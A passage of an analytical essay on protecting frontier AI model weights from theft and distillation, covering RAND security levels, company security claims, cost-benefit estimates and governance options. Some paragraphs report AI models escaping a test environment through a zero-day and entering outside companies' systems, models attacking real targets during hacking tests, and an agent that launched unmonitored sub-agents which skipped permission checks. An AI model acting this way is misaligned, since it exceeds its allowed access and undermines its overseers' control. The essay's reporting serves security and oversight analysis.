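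The number of layers shows how fast the requirements grow. If each layer has an even chance of stopping an intruder, the intruder gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If an administrator can switch off several at once, those layers protect no better than one.

Several of the requirements come from the programs described earlier. SL3 includes the Pentagon's 110 requirements for contractors with sensitive data and its additional requirements for the most critical contracts. SL5 includes protection equal to the American rules for top-secret compartmented information. The CIA had such rules when Aldrich Ames carried its files out in plastic bags, so formal compliance would not be enough.

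RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it said that no company could yet achieve this, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies. An SL5 standard followed in 2026, but companies still have to build and test what it describes.

The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed on the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to its weights to a few dozen people at most. The levels are therefore useful as shared terms for discussing security, but unlike a safe's rating, they do not come from a timed test.

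### Where the companies stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, it cited two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

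Anthropic's objection has some merit, because an outsider cannot see how many people can reach the weights or whether the alarms work, and the company might have defences that it sensibly keeps secret. But an outsider can also miss weaknesses, so the objection doesn't show that the rating was too low.

Anthropic's own description of its security fits the rating fairly well. The company protects its more capable models to a standard it calls ASL-3, which is different from RAND's SL3. In its February report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 was meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminals and corporate spies. Like the August report, it excluded the most capable state attackers. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed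 to stop insiders, so by its own account Anthropic was aiming a little below SL3 on insider threats. Earlier programs did worst against insiders such as Klaus Fuchs, John Walker and Ames, who all had lasting access to what they stole.

Anthropic lists ten notable controls. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to weights, blocks unapproved software on staff devices, and makes privileged users log in again every hour. Its systems also refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the user has a valid login, which should make a stolen login much less useful to a hacker abroad. These are sensible defenses against known kinds of theft. But the list doesn't show how well each control works, and Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten in the August report, according to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's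 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In that report Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could reliably stop the most capable attackers. It expected the problem to get harder for three reasons. New data centres come from many providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. And as companies block easier ways to copy a model, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A company gains little by admitting that it cannot stop foreign spies, so Anthropic's admission is probably the best public evidence on its own security. Its statement about its competitors is weaker evidence, because it cannot inspect their systems.

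There is less evidence about OpenAI. A hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* by attacksurfaceai. The paper also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but this rating may not be fully independent of RAND's view, since it uses RAND's scale and much of the same public information.

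Both companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. He quotes the head of the security firm Strider as saying that foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people, which few software engineers do, but hiring them doesn't give a company the authority to tap a foreign embassy's telephones.

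An incident in April 2026 shows that AI companies can also be breached through their suppliers. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had accessed the weights. But detection took much longer than the response, and a foreign intelligence service could have asked the model a great many questions in that time.

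### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

No foreign state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by many governments, found no such case as of December 2025, and the Financial Times report a year later described weak defences rather than a known theft.

Models have leaked in other ways, though these leaks don't show what a spy service can do. RAND says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

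Charges in October 2026 over a recording device at OpenAI are so far only allegations, and they do not prove a theft or any state's involvement. A recording device is much better suited to picking up conversations about research than to copying terabytes of weights, so the case may be more relevant to protecting research insights than to protecting weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is mildly reassuring at best. Anthropic and OpenAI have only recently become obvious targets for the most capable spy services, and American authorities took years to identify most of the spies in the Manhattan Project. A thief would also have good reason to keep quiet, so as to steal the next model too.

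### Copying a model through its answers

Securing the weights does not stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers, which the company sells. If 10,000 recorded sessions contained 10,000 words each, they would total about 600 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model. They would leave the company's systems as ordinary customer traffic.

Distillation usually doesn't produce a full copy. The rival still needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on, and the model mainly learns skills the rival thought to ask about. But distillation takes far less effort and carries far less risk than stealing weights. The hackers who stole the C-17 files spent months preparing to enter Boeing's network, whereas a distiller can often open an account, or thousands under false names. This helps explain why several Chinese companies have relied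 so heavily on distillation, a reliance the September 2026 joint advisory warned about.

Companies have some defences. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects about 10,000 or more sessions and the copied material clearly improves another model at coding, hacking or biology tasks. To make copied sessions less useful, it shows users only a summary of the model's private reasoning. For Fable 5, a public model, it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text written between steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered sessions improved clearly less at coding and hacking than models trained on the originals, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

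These defences also affect honest users who, as thezvi points out, may want to see more of a model's reasoning to check what it is doing, but now see less of it.

Weight security therefore matters most for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot distil. To get Model 2's abilities, outsiders would have to steal its weights, get access through an insider or reproduce those abilities through their own research. But Anthropic protected the model only to ASL-3, which thezvi considered inadequate.

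### Does AI-run hacking make the old cases too optimistic?

AI probably makes it easier for states to break in over a network. In the earlier cases, even states were short of skilled hackers and zero-days, and AI can supply more of both. The Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* describes what it calls the first reported AI spying campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believed worked for the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets, including large technology firms and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* says that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources".

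More attempts can undo much of the benefit of better security. In the earlier example, spies made ten attempts a year, and better security cut each attempt's chance of success to one in 50, so the average wait for a theft was five years. If AI lets spies make 100 attempts a year, the average wait falls to six months. To get back to five years, the defender would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to one in 500.

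Models have also broken into real systems without anyone telling them to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a zero-day and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own past tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, which Anthropic had not noticed until this review.

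The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw something similar that month. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets outside the test, according to ai.rud.is. These conditions were unusual. Criminals using the public versions would face more obstacles, but a state that had stolen the weights could remove the safeguards itself.

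These incidents show that models can now do some things that used to take a skilled team, including finding and using a zero-day, but not that a model could steal another leading model's weights from a company watching for it. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner described a model breaching classified systems, which would be closer to such a theft, but outsiders can do little to check a claim about classified systems. The same goes for reports that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI tool against the CIA and FBI.

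AI agents inside the companies are a new kind of insider. They write code, start other agents and sometimes have access to very sensitive systems. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on such a system. The agent started others that could skip permission checks, and nobody was monitoring any of them. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which the company believes was a mistake. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of its sensitive systems. An outside attacker who took over such an agent would gain its access.

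Defenders can use AI too. Before releasing Mythos 5's capabilities more widely, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which organisations use its models to find and fix flaws in important software. AI could also read the kind of logs that agencies used to ignore, such as the FBI's record of Robert Hanssen's searches. But defenders who have the technology don't always use it everywhere. Anthropic's monitors, for example, check only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic.

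AI changes insider spying less than it changes network break-ins. Ames and Walker needed only a job with access to secrets, a grievance or a debt, and a Soviet embassy to approach. Their cases are still a good, if discouraging, guide to what an employee can do. The network cases are a worse guide, because they date from a time when sophisticated break-ins required skilled people. RAND also defined its security levels in that period. If AI lets a criminal group operate like a state intelligence service, a company that built its defences to SL3 in 2024 may no longer be able to stop criminals.

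## What return can spending on weight security be expected to bring?

Basic protection for weights, such as limiting who can copy them, very probably pays for itself. It is much harder to say whether a company should pay to stop a top-priority operation by a state. Most public figures for the cost of stopping one are guesses, and so is any figure for the damage a theft would do.

### What is known about the price

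The most reliable cost estimates are for the least expensive security measures. SL3 includes the 110 security requirements that the Pentagon sets for contractors, and the Small Business Administration estimates that complying can cost a small firm up to about $593,800. A large AI company would pay more, but only a small fraction of what it spends on training models.

The figures for SL5 are much larger and rougher. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo says that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo led RAND's study of weight security, so the estimate is informed, but it has no breakdown. Part of the money would presumably buy buildings and equipment that an AI company needs anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much lower.

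Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, made another estimate in February 2024. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but warned that the figure was not well calibrated. For a company that spends $9 billion a year, a third would be $3 billion. Data centres costing $30 billion would also come to $3 billion a year if the company spread the cost over ten years, but both figures are too loose for the agreement to mean much. SL4 has no comparable public estimate, though RAND says it requires sacrificing significantly more productivity than the levels below it.

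Ladish also said that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double it. These figures don't show what share of the company's staff or budget goes to security today.

Estimates of how long SL5 would take are uncertain too. RAND's 2024 report says only that some measures may take years. The five-year figure comes from Ladish's account of RAND's earlier work and covers only some of the research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

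Slower work could cost more than all the equipment. The draft standard requires a network with no outside connections. The weights are held in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building, and staff have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

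In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) warned that the strict compartmentalization typical of government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She leads the task force, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. But RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much such measures would cost, as Leo Szilard and General Groves did about the Manhattan Project.

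Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated research environments to measure how much they reduce productivity, but its October 2026 update gives no result. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Isolation may cost less as AI takes over more research. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating its own research, whose best models would be worth more doing that work than serving customers. Such a company would lose less by cutting those models off from the internet.

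### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Suppose that a theft of weights would do $10 billion of damage and has a 30% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $3 billion a year. Suppose also that a security program costs $1 billion a year, including $700 million for staff and equipment and $300 million in losses from slower work.

If the program halves the chance of theft, it averts $1.5 billion of expected loss a year. Subtracting the program's cost leaves a net gain of $0.5 billion.

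The program would bring the same return if it prevented no thefts but delayed each one until the model had lost half its value. Spies would still have a 30% chance of succeeding each year, but each theft would do only $5 billion of damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say better methods have halved computing needs every eight months. If a model's value falls at the same rate, the program would have to delay each theft by eight months.

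Some of the averted loss may return by another route. A rival that fails to steal the weights might distil the model, or an employee might explain how it works. The general formula is

net gain = (1 − r) × averted loss − direct cost − slowed work,

where r is the share of the averted loss that happens anyway. If r is a third, the program really averts only $1 billion a year, and the net gain is zero.

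A 10% rise in any one of the damage, the chance of theft or the share of that chance the program removes would add $150 million a year to the net gain. A 10% cut in the program's total cost would add $100 million. Equal percentage changes in the inputs therefore have similar effects, but the inputs differ more in how uncertain they are, so the table shows the effect of changing one at a time across a wide but plausible range.

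| Input | In the example | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from a theft | $10 billion | $2 billion: net loss of $0.7 billion | $50 billion: net gain of $6.5 billion |
| Yearly chance of theft | 30% | 5%: net loss of $0.75 billion | 60%: net gain of $2 billion |
| Share of that chance removed | 50% | 10%: net loss of $0.7 billion | 90%: net gain of $1.7 billion |
| Share of averted loss that returns | None | None: net gain of $0.5 billion | Two-thirds: net loss of $0.5 billion |
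| Slowed work | $0.3 billion | None: net gain of $0.8 billion | $2 billion: net loss of $1.2 billion |

The damage from a theft matters most, because reasonable people could put it almost anywhere in that range. A company that counts only its own lost sales might estimate $2 billion, while a government that fears a rival's weapons research might estimate $50 billion. With the other inputs unchanged, this program pays for itself if a theft would do more than about $6.7 billion of damage. The owner may find it easier to judge whether the damage would exceed that threshold than to settle on an exact figure.

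### How quickly do rivals match a model?

The damage from stolen weights depends heavily on how soon a rival would have an equally good model anyway. Andrew Lohn estimated in 2026 that Chinese models tend to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. The gap may be shrinking. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who think China is catching up through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but it doesn't give a rate.

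Suppose the example's $10 billion damage estimate assumes that a rival would otherwise need a year to match the stolen model. If the rival would need only six months, the theft saves it half as much time, and the damage might be about $5 billion. The same program would then avert $750 million in damage a year at a cost of $1 billion, for a net loss of $250 million.

Distillation partly explains why the gap is so short. Anthropic caught three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generating more than 16 million conversations with Claude to train their own systems. Stopping most distillation would probably slow rivals down and make the weights more worth guarding, so defences against distillation and theft increase each other's value.

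For the risk of misuse, the best open-weight model matters more than the best Chinese one. Once anyone can download a model that helps with biological weapons, a terrorist has little reason to steal another with the same ability.

### How much should companies spend?

Anne Neuberger and Brianna Rosen want AI companies to do much more, with help from the government. According to Faisal, Neuberger thinks the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks of AI. This criticism is fair, because a company that warns of catastrophic misuse has implied that a theft could do enormous damage. If a theft did $50 billion of damage, halving the chance of theft in the example would be worth up to $7.5 billion a year.

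Others doubt that any amount of money would be enough. In an online discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies will need "state-proof" security once AI greatly speeds up AI research, by which he meant an 80% to 90% chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. A commenter who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could achieve this for a file in constant use. The commenter thought that strict enough measures would practically shut a developer down, and that it would be better to prepare for what happens after a theft.

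Greenblatt's definition sets a probability of theft over a fixed period, so we can estimate the value of meeting it. It implies a yearly chance of theft of about 5% to 11%. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, reducing the chance to that level from the example's 30% would avert $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in expected losses a year. That is less than the $3 billion yearly cost that the rough SL5 estimates suggest, so the security would not be worth buying. If a theft would do $50 billion of damage, the same reduction would avert about $10 billion to $12 billion a year, far more than the security would cost.

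Two years is also a long time for a model. If its commercial value halves every eight months, only an eighth is left after two years. Greenblatt's standard would therefore protect most of the commercial value even though it is far from perfect. The commenter may still be right that the standard is unachievable, and some of RAND's experts were just as pessimistic about SL5.

Another argument against heavy spending is that a rival gains little by stealing a model it could match within months through distillation or independent progress. Thiergart answers that security would still matter if China caught up, because a close race gives each side more reason to sabotage the other. A company that lost a few weeks at the wrong moment might never recover its position. She adds that other countries with capable hackers would still have reasons to attack.

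The worked example leaves out sabotage, so it understates the return on measures that prevent both theft and sabotage. War on the Rocks cites an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI that describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Many measures against theft would not help against sabotage. For example, limiting how fast data can leave a building does not protect its power supply. Tighter control over who can change important code, however, helps against both spies and saboteurs.

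### What to buy first

History suggests starting with cheap, ordinary measures, such as the bag searches and log reviews that might have stopped Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2026, when it postponed part of its work on isolated networks so that staff could concentrate on a long list of smaller improvements. It argues that security depends on the weakest link, and it aims to finish most of the improvements by July 2027.

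Limits on copying should probably come first. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make full copies. A short access list would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs or Aldrich Ames, whose jobs would have put them on almost any list, so limiting how much each person can take matters more.

RAND suggests giving each researcher a monthly output quota of one gigabyte. It also advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full file, because compressed copies still work well and parts of a model may be useful alone. For a two-terabyte model, a tenth is 200 gigabytes, which would take one researcher almost 17 years to remove but 50 researchers working together only four months. The quota costs little in equipment, but it would rule out some popular tools for debugging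 models and studying how they work, which need full access to the weights.

**Faster detection** comes next, and for weights the owner has to detect the intrusion before the thief finishes copying. The 230-day delay from limiting outgoing data falls to about 23 days if the thief needs only a tenth of the file. An owner could still stop the theft after discovering the intrusion at 14 days, the median in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, but not after a year.

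By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI agents. Such monitoring slows researchers less than isolation does, but someone has to act on what the records contain.

**Supplier controls** would have prevented more of the F-35 losses than better security at Lockheed. An AI company can start by storing its weights with fewer suppliers, which requires little spending on equipment but may reduce sales if customers prefer a cloud service it doesn't use. It should also check the firms that have privileged access to its models, since contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.

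Hardware protection is likely to arrive last, but companies have to start on it now. Microsoft could move its signing keys into existing hardware modules, whereas AI companies need new features in AI chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current chips have gaps, and some makers do not design their security to cover physical attacks. New features take years to develop, and a customer has to ask for them while the maker is still designing the chip.

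Nevo and the task force both recommend preparing for SL5 without necessarily switching it on. This is a sensible way to spend under uncertainty, because a company pays early for the parts that take longest and accepts slower work only if it has to. But switching on SL5 would take up to six months, about as long as Chinese developers currently need to match a leading model, so a company that waited until it had finished a dangerous model could be too late.

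Experts also rank security measures differently by importance than by cost-effectiveness. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where standards for testing AI companies' security with simulated attacks came second. That second-place ranking deserves some caution because three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, although they disclosed this and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

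### Who should pay?

If the company bore only $4 billion of the $10 billion loss in the example and the public bore the rest, halving the chance of theft would save the company $600 million a year. That is less than the program's $1 billion cost, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it. The public would gain another $900 million a year. A subsidy of a little over $400 million would make the program worth buying for the company and still leave the public better off.

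Nevo also attributes low spending to competition, since a company may fall behind its rivals if it alone pays for strong security. IFP, the American think tank that published Nevo's essay, calls the result a "clear market failure". A rule covering every American developer would reduce this problem without a subsidy, but it would not bind foreign competitors.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to raise security, drawing on seven existing American regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care:

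- Mandatory government standards would bring the most security and the heaviest burden on companies.
- Requirements for companies that sell AI to the federal government would bring a moderate amount of both, but companies could avoid them by not selling to it.
- Certification by the industry itself would be easier on companies and probably weaker.
- Voluntary cooperation would impose almost no burden and improve security only in places.

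These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the Pentagon's experience with contractors that assessed themselves. The Pentagon also ran short of outside assessors, so a government that wants binding rules for AI companies should train assessors before the rules take effect.

It seems reasonable for companies to pay for ordinary security and for taxpayers to fund what companies cannot buy. Ladish thinks technology companies have the best defenders but governments have the best attackers, who can also test a company with methods that would be illegal for anyone else. Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems with realistic attacks every three months. Nevo also wants the government to fund small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them, which could provide emergency protection if a model turns out to be dangerous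 after training. Thiergart suggests rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. That model is worrying because in 1999 Rudman's panel found serious weaknesses in those laboratories' computer security and counterintelligence.
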